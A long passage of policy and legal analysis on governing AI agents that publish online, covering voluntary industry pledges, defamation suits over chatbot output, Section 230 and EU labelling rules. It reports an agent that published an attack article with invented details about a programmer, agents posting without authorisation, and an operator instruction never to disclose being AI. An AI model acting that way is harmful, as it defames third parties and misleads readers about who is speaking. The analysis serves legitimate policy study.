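The outside auditor is the most useful part, because nobody outside a company can otherwise verify its promises. An auditor with real access might have asked OpenAI about the 18,000 unexplained posts well before September. The new dates also give reporters something to check. But "aim" is a weak commitment, and the White House announced no penalty for missing a date.

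Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither creates a common auditor nor sets a single testing method. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but the law sets the accounting rules and a regulator can punish a careless auditor. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. The public may therefore learn that a company has hired an auditor without learning what the auditor found.

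The accord also has little to do with most of the harm that publishing agents can cause. It lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to monitor. Its promise about unintended access would arguably cover the agents that posted on DSEWiki. It would not cover MJ Rathbun, whose access was intended, since it published its article on its own website with credentials its operator had given it.

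The accord also doesn't bind anyone who didn't sign it. Hindustan Times lists the chief executives of Microsoft and AMD, Amazon's founder and two Palantir executives among those who attended the September meeting without signing. A company may have good reasons not to sign, but the six signatories must then compete with firms that have made no such promise.

### Why some developers now ask for law

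On 30 November, several leading developers asked for limits that would apply to all of them. Amodei went furthest, outlining five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on using AI to build better AI, and a pace of development tied to progress on safety. He also wanted the government to be able to block a model's training or release. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he welcomed the White House accord but argued that a single company backing out of its promises could endanger the public.

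OpenAI's statement that day, *People must remain in control of the future*, was less specific about law. It defends competition as a way to drive progress, give people choice and help prevent a concentration of power. But OpenAI also wants shared standards, so that those who are more cautious are not at "a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). These two complaints match the premises about market share and verification almost exactly.

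*MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that OpenAI had already published a blueprint in June for a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law. Microsoft, which had not signed the accord, was blunter. Its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said that "there is no path forward without regulation".

VandeHei and Allen conclude that the companies don't trust themselves or each other. The companies' statements are better evidence that they distrust each other than that they distrust themselves. Amodei still thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and OpenAI complains about what its rivals might be doing. A company in the game would say much the same, since it would keep its gates if it could be sure that its rival would too.

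Anthropic's conduct shows how much competition matters. Amodei proposes a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own, roughly a sixth to a quarter of what Amodei would require of every company. Even 14 days is more than the law now requires, and a first trial could reasonably be short. But the gap is about what we would expect if companies are reluctant to wait while their rivals don't.

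Others are more skeptical of the appeals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. Representative Greg Casar, who had questioned OpenAI about its agents, wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026).

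These appeals are about losing control of very powerful systems. None of the five principles would require an agent to get approval before posting about a private person, so Shambaugh would have gained little from them.

### What self-regulation does well

Speed is the clearest advantage of self-regulation. xAI stopped Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 within 16 hours, whereas Ofcom had not ruled on Grok's images almost 11 months after opening its investigation. A developer can change a system prompt in minutes, but a regulator has to take time to gather evidence and hear the company's reply, which protects companies from unfair penalties.

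Developers also know more about their models than anyone else, and can revise their rules as the models change. The full version of GPT-2, which OpenAI considered too risky to release right away, had 1.5 billion weights. A law that restricted models above that size would now cover even the small Llama 3.1 8B. But a company that can quickly loosen an outdated rule can also loosen a useful one, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which it has done.

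OpenAI proposes shared limits with thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It has decided to publish its own progress on that measure, even though the information is commercially sensitive. Few regulators would have had the expertise to design such a test. The drawback of relying on a developer's expertise is that the developer also decides what the test leaves out. Perplexity, for example, doesn't measure whether a model's posts about people are true.

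Companies have also paused when no law made them, contrary to the crudest form of the incentive argument. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September for safety and security work, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. InfoCom reports that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, and that Amodei ruled out a security incident as the cause.

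Anthropic delayed its model nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, so a company can behave better than its written rules, as well as worse. The delay may have been easier because Anthropic was ahead. OpenAI's pause followed months of embarrassing incidents, when carrying on would have had drawbacks too. We can't infer much from either pause about how a company that was losing customers would behave.

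Amodei defends voluntary restraint by arguing that companies also compete to look responsible, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few people do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead strengthens this influence but also speeds up the whole field.

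thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting story but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also considers the "top" that Anthropic is racing towards badly inadequate. The story has another limitation, which is that candidates can reward only what they know about. They may have heard of a published safety report, but they are unlikely to know how well a company monitors customers' accounts for hostile posts.

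Reputation could still change the game. Suppose enough customers, such as newspapers and banks, prefer agents with approval gates that a company earns 5 instead of 8 if it alone drops them. Each company then does better to keep the gates if its rival keeps them (6 against 5), but still does better to drop them if its rival drops them (4 against 3). A voluntary pledge can then work without any penalty, because each company mainly needs to know that the other will keep it. Self-regulation is therefore most promising where customers want the restraint and can see whether they are getting it. A newspaper that could lose a lawsuit over an agent's mistake may want an approval gate, but someone running a thousand fake accounts doesn't.

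Government regulation could also threaten free speech, because a government that can order developers to block harmful posts might use the same power against its critics. Suppose a residents' group uses an agent to publish a daily newsletter attacking a city's tram plans. If the developer's rules forbid this, the group can switch to another model, but it can't opt out of a law that does. Even requiring operators to give their names, which would have helped Shambaugh, could expose a whistleblower.

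This objection is strong against laws about what an agent may say, but weaker against laws that require developers to report incidents or allow audits, since those laws don't control what anyone publishes. Private control can also endanger speech. Nearly all the agents in the index rely on models from three companies, so a restriction that all three adopted would be hard to avoid without an open-weight model.

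### Would rules entrench the largest firms?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means that regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that mandatory testing and auditing are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He added that the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

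The arithmetic supports his concern. If compliance costs every company $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue spends 0.01% of it on compliance, while one with $10 million spends half. A large developer could support such a rule in good faith and still benefit when smaller competitors gave up.

Exempting small developers is the obvious remedy, and Amodei's proposal is aimed at the most advanced models, but this leaves a serious gap for publishing agents. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Hackenburg and colleagues made one such model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, and an operator who wanted to run a thousand fake accounts would have good reason to choose it. A rule limited to large developers would therefore miss some of the worst operators, but extending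 it to every model would impose the costs that Sacks describes. Rules for operators or for the platforms that host the posts might avoid part of this problem.

Sacks's objection also applies to voluntary arrangements. The six signatories of the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which the accord says may later become law. Smaller companies could then have to follow rules that their largest competitors wrote. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some smaller companies were already unhappy in August, when the government was keeping its rules for advanced AI private and meeting the major developers at the White House. Legislation is at least more open, because a legislature has to publish a bill before passing it.

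A rule can also help both the public and a large company. Sacks gives a good reason to examine who would pay for each proposal, but a company's motive for supporting a rule doesn't determine whether the rule is good.

### What happened in the chemical industry

AI companies' promises are too recent for anyone to have measured their long-term effects. The chemical industry has a longer record of self-regulation. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical producers started the Responsible Care programme the following year, and the main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours. For years the American programme did not require outside inspections or set explicit penalties.

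*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of the industry's self-regulation programme were reducing their pollution more slowly than other American chemical companies. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used data from 1988 to 2001 and took more care to compare similar plants. It estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. One possible reason is that membership gave some companies a good reputation they hadn't earned, which reduced the pressure on them to improve.

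Researchers could discover this only because American law required large plants, members or not, to report their toxic emissions to a public register. Developers have no comparable duty to report how many of their agents' posts were false or unauthorised, so outsiders would have a hard time finding out whether the promises of 2023 or the White House accord had made publishing agents more harmful or much safer.

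In a companion study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that the programme did better on accidents, which it reduced. The difference makes sense if companies are most careful about harm that they suffer themselves. An explosion can wreck a company's own plant and kill its workers, while air pollution drifts over the neighbours. Stolen weights or a breach of another company's systems are more like the explosion, because they lose the developer money and customers. A false article about a stranger mainly harms someone outside the company, as pollution does, so a developer's own rules are least likely to be enough to prevent that kind of harm.

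## Who is liable for what an AI system publishes?

Defenders of self-regulation can reply that a developer's own rules are never the only restraint, because an injured outsider can sue. In August 2026, an Alabama jury awarded $9.25 million to a former college basketball player after The New York Times wrongly placed him at the scene of a homicide, according to WXSM-AM's *Jury rules NY Times defamed former Alabama player* (2026). The risk of such damages gives any publisher a reason to check its facts, even without a regulator. But the player knew whom to sue, and people at the newspaper had written and read the story, whereas an AI agent may publish a story that no person has written or read.

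US defamation law varies by state, but a claimant generally has to prove a false statement of fact about them, publication to at least one other person, fault, and damage.

### A false statement of fact

Courts judge a statement by how a reasonable reader would understand it, so the statement doesn't need a human author. AI companies have argued that reasonable readers don't take a chatbot's output as fact.

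OpenAI won the first case of its kind, a defamation suit over ChatGPT's output. In May 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. The summary falsely said that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host with no part in the case, of fraud and embezzlement, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). Walters sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) explains that OpenAI had warned users about inaccurate output, and that Riehl admitted he had not believed the summary.

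Google made a similar argument against James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative. Keene says Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reported that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. In September 2026, a federal judge in Illinois let part of his case go ahead because the two sides disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

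Disclaimers would be much less help to the operator of a publishing agent. Someone reading the bicycle shop's blog has not accepted a chatbot's terms of use and may see no warning, especially if the agent has instructions never to identify itself as AI.

But a claimant usually can't sue over an opinion. Much of MJ Rathbun's article about Scott Shambaugh, such as the charge that he was guarding a "little fiefdom", would probably count as opinion. Shambaugh would have a better claim over the details that the agent invented and presented as fact, if they were damaging enough.

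### Publication to one person or to everyone

A statement counts as published once one person other than the claimant has read it. But when a chatbot answers people privately, the claimant may struggle to find out who saw what.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. He listed 22 false statements by its AI products, including that he had shot a man in the leg. He cited two unnamed people who had asked him about such claims. He also relied on a statement by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he accused of constant lying.

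The objection is a good one, since a model may invent what it says about its own audience, as it may invent the rest. But Judge Adams (2026) allowed *Starbuck v. Google LLC* to continue in July 2026, because at that stage a Delaware court asks only whether the claimant could conceivably win. She expected that it might be difficult later to prove who had received the statements. She also noted that Delaware law, unlike the Georgia test, doesn't require a reader to have believed the statement.

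People and organisations can more easily discover what an AI system has said about them when it posts publicly. In August 2025, Grok's account on X told a German user that several organisations, including the campaigning association Campact, depended heavily on state funding. Campact denied receiving any. It found the claim because the exchange was public, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*. Campact obtained a preliminary injunction against xAI 48 days after the post.

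The Hamburg court reasoned that users will give Grok's statements particular weight, rather than discount them because a machine made them, since Grok describes them as fact-based (LG Hamburg, 2025). It also held that xAI had adopted the statements as its own by presenting them on an account it operated. xAI also developed Grok, but the court relied on its role as the account's operator. The same reasoning would apply to someone who rents a model from another company and lets it post.

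### Fault when nobody read the text

The required level of fault depends on who the claimant is. A private person usually has to show at least negligence, meaning that the publisher failed to take reasonable care. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and must prove this at trial with clear and convincing evidence.

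If nobody read a post before it was published, it's hard to show that anyone knew it was false. As Adams explained, the claimant must trace actual malice to the people responsible for the publication. In Walters's case, the Georgia court found that a company's general awareness that its model sometimes invents things was not enough to show actual malice.

A complaint can change this. Starbuck says that he sent notices to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and that the 22 statements came afterwards. He also relies on an "admission" by Google's AI that Google deliberately designed it to harm people whose politics its executives disliked. Adams called this theory "sensational" but let him pursue it, and Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, singles it out as a novel way of proving malice. The notices are much better evidence than the "admission", because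 a chatbot can invent a confession as easily as it can invent a criminal conviction. Keene also complained to Google, in May 2025. He says the company apologised privately but was still publishing false claims about him in September 2026.

Notifying a company of a false claim helps the victim less when the claim is in a blog post than when it comes from a chatbot. A chatbot may generate the same false claim again for each new user, so a company that has received a complaint can be at fault for the later answers. A blog post usually counts as a single publication, however long it stays online, and fault depends mainly on what the publisher knew when the post went up. The victim of an agent's post can complain only after that, so the complaint does little to establish fault.

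The actual-malice rule also gives operators an incentive not to read drafts, because an operator who reads a draft, doubts it and approves it anyway may be acting recklessly. Simply failing to investigate is not enough to show actual malice, but the Supreme Court has held that deliberately avoiding the truth can be. A claimant might use that holding against an operator who told an agent to stop asking questions.

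A private claimant has an easier task, because leaving an agent unsupervised can itself be careless.

### Damage

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has some of the clearest evidence of financial loss. In late 2024 it noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had seen in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong* reports that the company tried Google's correction tools without success. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025, and Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025) puts the claimed loss at hundreds of thousands of dollars in contracts.

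Few victims can trace their losses so directly, since an employer who rejects an applicant because of something online, for example, has no reason to say so. Some states presume damage from the most serious accusations, such as committing a crime. Adams accepted Starbuck's account of emotional distress as sufficient for now.

### Where the cases stand

Starbuck had sued Meta before he sued Google. Its chatbot had falsely linked him to the 2021 riot at the US Capitol, and he said the false statements went on for nine months after he first asked Meta to stop. The case ended in a settlement and a public apology from a Meta executive, according to Milo and Wheeler (2026), in *Who is to blame when AI defames?*

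| Case | Who could see the claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | One journalist | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Users of Meta's chatbot | Settled |
| Wolf River v. Google | People searching for the company | No public ruling on liability known |
| Starbuck v. Google | Users of Google's AI products | Allowed to proceed in July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | People searching for Keene | Allowed to proceed in part; complaint amended in October 2026 |
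| Campact v. xAI (Hamburg) | Anyone on X | Preliminary injunction in September 2025 |
| Two publishers v. Google (Munich) | People searching for the publishers | Preliminary injunction in May 2026 |

None of the American claimants in the table has won damages from a court. The rulings for Starbuck and Keene only let their cases continue. Google had agreed, for its motion against Starbuck, to assume that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide that question.

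Few people have sued so far. In *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy counted the eighth and ninth American claims over AI output. No publicly known suit appears to concern something an agent published unprompted. The Grok case is the closest, but Grok was replying to a user.

### Negligence and the operator's responsibility

Negligence is also a separate claim, in which the claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused harm. American courts rarely let someone avoid the requirements of defamation by relabelling the complaint as negligence, so they usually consider care as part of a defamation claim when the harm is to reputation. A separate negligence claim would matter more if an agent's post caused another kind of harm, such as an injury to someone who followed dangerous advice about brakes on the bicycle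 shop's blog.

Even then, the reader might lose. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had become severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. It held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's contents. But that publisher had not written the book, and a court might expect more of an operator whose own agent generated the advice.

One way to judge reasonable care is a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm:

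B < P × L

Suppose the shop owner takes ten minutes to check a post and values her time at $30 an hour, so B is $5. If one post in 10,000 is harmful and she would catch every such post, checking is worthwhile only if the average harm from a harmful post, L, exceeds $50,000. But if one in 500 posts about named people is harmful, the threshold for those posts is $2,500. She could therefore reasonably let the agent publish its maintenance tips without reading them and still be careless if she didn't check what it wrote about her rival.

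Courts can also compare a defendant with the rest of its industry, as the Georgia court did in Walters's case. It found that OpenAI had not been negligent, after hearing from OpenAI's expert that the company "leads the AI industry" in reducing mistaken output, according to Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies*. Liability can therefore depend partly on how well the industry regulates itself, because if every developer does little to prevent false claims, the best of them can still look careful. But courts can hold a defendant to a higher standard than its industry's. In 1932 Hand found tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most of their competitors didn't carry them either.

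An operator can't easily blame the agent. Employers can be liable for what their employees do, but software is not a legal person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. In 2024, a Canadian small-claims tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot. Reingold (2026), in *When AI Speaks For Itself*, cites that case when discussing an agent that attacked Shambaugh, a programmer, and concludes that the people or companies that design, deploy or control such agents may be liable. The comparison is imperfect because the airline had misled its own customer, while Shambaugh had no dealings with the operator.

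The developer is harder to hold liable. It supplied text to the operator's software, and the operator decided to let that software publish. A claimant would have to show that the developer was at fault. Hawthorne (2026) notes that leaders of AI companies have recently said that even the most sophisticated safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorised actions, and that third parties may be harmed. Such statements would make it difficult for a developer to call the harm unforeseeable. But foreseeing a risk does not prove carelessness, and the developer could point to its safeguards and usage policy.

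### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, could block a claim before a court considers any of this. Under it, nobody who provides or uses an interactive computer service can be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that "another information content provider" supplied. An information content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. If a customer posts a false review on the bicycle shop's website, the rival can sue the customer but generally not the shop.

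Many lawyers doubt that a company can use this protection for its own model's output, because the model composes the words. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, have said that it does not cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. But a developer could argue that a model only rearranges other people's writing in response to a user's request, much as a search engine does when it shows extracts from websites.

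The developer's argument is strongest when an AI summary accurately repeats a false article and weakest when the model invents the accusation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* (2026) describes a suit by a Utah man who says that sex-crime allegations against him appeared only in Google's AI Overview and had no source. The question remains unsettled, partly because defendants have often relied on other arguments. Google, for example, did not include Section 230 among its three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case.

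Operators might try to use the law too, since it protects users as well as companies. An operator could claim that the text came from "another" provider, the model's developer. This argument would be weak for someone who wrote a persona file and ordered the agent to blog, because that person helped develop the content, but stronger for someone who only chose a subject. If courts accepted the operator's argument and also excused the developer for lack of fault, the victim would have nobody to sue.

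The company that hosts an agent's blog faces much less legal risk because someone else supplied the text. American courts have held since the 1990s that a host keeps its protection even after it learns that a post is defamatory. The rival shop can ask the host to take down the post about its brakes, but it usually can't win damages if the host refuses. A platform that publishes posts by its own model, as X does with Grok's, will find it harder to claim that the content came from someone else.

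German courts treat AI summaries more strictly. In May 2026 a Munich court ordered Google to stop its AI Overviews from associating a publishing company with fraud and subscription traps, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I, 2026). ASIS International (2026) reports that Google had not corrected the claims after a warning letter. Search engines usually have some protection from liability because they link to other people's pages, but the AI Overview had generated the false connections itself.

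### Suing an anonymous operator

If Shambaugh had wanted to sue while MJ Rathbun's operator was still unknown, in many American courts he could have filed a claim against a "John Doe" and asked for permission to demand records from companies that might know who that was. The obvious candidates were the companies that rented out the models, the host of the agent's website, and GitHub.

Such a search can take several steps. A host may have only an email address and a network address, in which case the claimant needs a second order against the email or internet company. Each company may have deleted its logs by then, and an operator who used a false name and a prepaid card may leave little to find. The model providers would also have to work out which account had produced the article, and Rathbun's operator had divided the work among several providers.

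Courts also protect anonymous speakers, since a company could otherwise file a weak claim just to identify a critic. Delaware's Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that before learning an anonymous speaker's identity, a claimant must try to notify the speaker and produce evidence for the parts of the case that don't depend on the speaker's state of mind. Courts in many other states apply similar tests. Shambaugh could probably have shown that some details were invented, but he would also have had to persuade the judge that they were damaging and were statements of fact rather than opinion.

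Shambaugh would then have had to prove fault. He would probably have counted as a private person, who needs to show only carelessness. The operator might have argued that maintaining a popular library made him a public figure, at least in debates about AI-written code, but that argument looks weak because a publisher can't turn someone into a public figure by attacking them. Giving an agent a combative persona and a standing order to blog, with no one reviewing its posts, is good evidence of carelessness.

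The expense could still make the case not worth bringing. Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, and in many states a claimant who loses early in a case about public speech must also pay the defendant's. Suppose, for illustration, that the search for the operator costs $15,000 and succeeds half the time, and that a full case then costs another $60,000 and has a 40% chance of success. The award would have to exceed $225,000 for the claimant to come out ahead on average, and the operator would have to be able to pay it.

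Lawsuits are also slow. Starbuck waited nine months to learn that his case against Google could continue. Walters lost his case against OpenAI after about two years. According to his brief to Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), the company had filed three motions to dismiss.

Many victims would rather have the post removed than receive money. American judges are very reluctant to order this before they have decided that a statement is false. In July 2026, a magistrate judge recommended refusing a university coach's request for an early order against songs he considered defamatory, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *U Tennessee Track & Field Head Coach Seeks Preliminary Injunction* (2026) reports. The Hamburg court, by contrast, acted without an oral hearing because the false post was still online, although xAI had been given a chance to respond and offered no evidence that its claim was true.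 The court valued the dispute at €10,000, which helps keep costs down because German legal fees depend largely on that value. Such an order would be of little use against an operator nobody could find.

### Where liability deters and where it fails

The threat of a lawsuit works best against a publisher that is easy to identify, has money and has seriously harmed one person. A newspaper that used a publishing agent would fit this description, and so would the bicycle shop, whose rival knows where to find it. Large AI companies fit it too when they publish under their own names, and Starbuck's settlement with Meta suggests that a lawsuit can get a response after complaints have failed. But Keene's experience, if his account is right, suggests that a company can treat occasional lawsuits as a business expense.

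Lawsuits are much less of a threat to operators who are anonymous or have nothing to lose. A careless hobbyist may not even know about the risk until someone sues.

Liability also fails when each victim loses too little to justify a lawsuit. For example, the 10,000 shops with unreviewed weekly blogs would together publish about 52 harmful posts a year. If each post cost its victim $2,000 and a lawsuit cost $20,000, no victim would sensibly sue. Together the victims would lose about $104,000 a year, and the operators would pay nothing. A group lawsuit would be difficult to organise because the posts would make different claims about different people and come from separate operators.

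Some false posts give nobody grounds to sue. If a thousand invented residents falsely say that a tram line will delay ambulances, the city may make a worse decision, but the posts haven't defamed anyone. Defamation law protects the reputation of a person or company, and there is no general right to sue over a lie that misleads the public.

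## What do binding rules and platform rules add, and at what cost?

A regulator can act even when no victim can sue. Since 2 August 2026, for example, the EU has required labels on much unreviewed AI text about public affairs, whether or not it is true. Websites, insurers and large customers also impose rules that the developer or operator of a publishing agent can't waive. Most of these rules are easier to apply to an identifiable company than to an anonymous operator like MJ Rathbun's.

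### What Article 50 requires

The EU's labelling rules are in Article 50 of its AI Act. Under the Act, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system and offers it under their own name, and a deployer is anyone who uses one professionally. A developer is usually a provider and an agent's operator is usually a deployer, though a company that builds an agent for its own use is both.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can identify them as AI output. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and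 someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

These duties took effect on 2 August. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force six days earlier, postponed the duty to mark output to 2 December for systems already on the market, as William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains. Operators got no extra time. A post that an agent wrote in July and published in August needed a label.

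In July, the European Commission set out how it interprets Article 50 in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines cover AI agents that deal with people while carrying out a task, including bots on social networks. A provider that can't predict whom an agent will meet should build the agent to identify itself as AI whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. A blog post alone probably doesn't count as an interaction, because the Commission has a two-way exchange in mind, but a reply to a reader's comment does. OpenClaw's sample order includes a rule never to identify as AI in public, which conflicts with the guidelines.

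The Commission also wants agents to disclose on whose behalf they are acting. This would have helped Scott Shambaugh more than an AI label, since he already knew that MJ Rathbun was an agent and needed to know who could switch it off. But Article 50 itself mentions only telling people that they are dealing with AI. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could decide that the law doesn't require agents to name anyone.

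### The exemption for reviewed text

The labelling duty for text applies to writing that a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read and that communicates knowledge, opinions or facts on a matter of public interest. The European Commission interprets public interest broadly, to include local politics, public services, health, consumer safety and any scientific or cultural development that may be a subject of public debate. The duty does not cover novels, most advertisements or most product descriptions.

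The bicycle shop's post about a brake recall would therefore need a label, because it concerns consumer safety, while a description of a new saddle probably would not. Posts about the tram line would need one too. Rathbun's article is harder to classify. It presented the rejection of a piece of code as discrimination against AI contributors, a subject people do debate, but a court might treat the dispute as a private quarrel.

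An operator can leave out the label only by meeting two conditions:

- A person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it before publication. The reviewer must examine its substance and have relevant knowledge, and must at least check the facts.
- A named person or organisation holds editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text. Readers must be able to find out who that is and how to make contact.

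An unsupervised agent fails the first condition by definition. The Commission says that automated review does not count, so having a second model check the draft doesn't help. Spelling checks and "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement" don't count either. If the shop owner approves her fortieth harmless draft without reading it, she loses her exemption even though she still has an approval gate. She also loses it if the agent makes substantive changes to a post after she approves it, which could easily happen with an agent that updates old articles overnight.

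The Commission's example of text that doesn't qualify for the labelling exemption is AI-generated articles on EU policy that a website posts with no deliberate human review. The site may publish as many of these articles as it likes, provided that it labels them. So the law doesn't require a human to approve articles before publication.

Whether this leads operators to review more depends on how much they dislike the label. A newspaper that expects to lose subscribers over an "AI" icon will pay someone to read the drafts, while a site that depends on search traffic may add the icon and keep publishing without review. If readers ignore labels, neither has much reason to review more.

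The requirement for a responsible person could be more useful than the label. An operator who claims the exemption has to publish contact details, which would save someone like Shambaugh the expense of asking a court to identify the operator. The requirement also gives operators a reason to read drafts, which the American actual-malice rule discourages.

Inspectors will find the review itself difficult to check. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) offers companies a standard way to comply. It asks signatories outside the established news media to write a review policy and describe the staff and procedures behind it, but signatories don't have to document individual reviews. This spares a small publisher a lot of paperwork, but an operator who approves everything unread can have the same file as one who checks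 every fact.

The burden on small publishers is lighter than it first appears, because they can label AI-generated text instead of reviewing it. Suppose one person runs a local newsletter in which an AI system drafts 20 items a week about council business. Checking each for ten minutes takes over three hours a week, which a volunteer may not have, while adding a label takes seconds. The burden falls mainly on publishers whose readers distrust labelled text, and on those who checked the facts but lack the "relevant knowledge" that the Commission expects of a reviewer.

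### Operators outside Article 50

Article 50 doesn't impose duties on people who use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission gives the example of someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. An activity becomes professional if it brings in money regularly or forms part of a trade or business.

Rathbun's operator apparently earned nothing from the project. An operator who did the same in the EU would probably be exempt from any duty to label the output. So would a volunteer who runs fake residents because he opposes trams, but a consultancy that did it for a fee would not. The exemption is reasonable in that few people want a market inspector checking private social media posts, but it was designed for people who use AI occasionally. A hobbyist's agent that publishes day and night can reach as many readers as a company's.

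Open-weight models create another gap. The Commission says Article 50 applies to complete open-source AI systems but not to components such as a model. If someone downloads a model, connects it to OpenClaw and runs it at home for fun, perhaps nobody in the chain has to mark or label the text.

Companies that only host other people's posts also have no duties under Article 50. The Commission encourages them to preserve labels and hidden marks, which platforms have often removed. The Digital Services Act, a separate law, can require the largest platforms to label deepfakes as part of managing their risks, but that provision covers pictures, sound and video, not written posts.

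The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. For small businesses, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a bicycle shop with a turnover of €400,000 could owe at most €12,000. If the shop's chance of being fined in a given year is one in a thousand, ignoring the rule costs it at most €12 a year on average, so its compliance will depend mostly on the owner's willingness to follow the law.

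National authorities do most of the enforcement, and not all of them were ready in August. The Polish article *Od 2 grudnia starsze generatory AI też muszą znakować treści* reports that Poland's regulator gained the power to inspect and fine on 28 October, 87 days after the duties began. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the EU's AI Office handles cases where one company provides both the model and the system, and that the Commission has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Anyone can complain about an unlabelled post, whether or not it harmed them. But an authority that receives a complaint about an anonymous blog will have to find its owner, as a private claimant would.

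### What the code asks of developers

About 190 companies and organisations had signed the code of practice by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission. The Commission names Lufthansa, Getty Images and the jeweller Bulgari among those that signed the part for deployers. It is useful to have these deployers signed up, but they weren't the ones people worried would run secret networks of fake residents.

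For pictures, sound and video, signatories normally add both a signed record of the file's origin and a hidden watermark. Plain text can't carry such a record, so it needs only a watermark, and the code by Bontcheva and colleagues requires one only for text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. A swarm whose posts average 150 tokens would therefore publish mostly unmarked text, even if its operator rented the model from a signatory that followed the code exactly.

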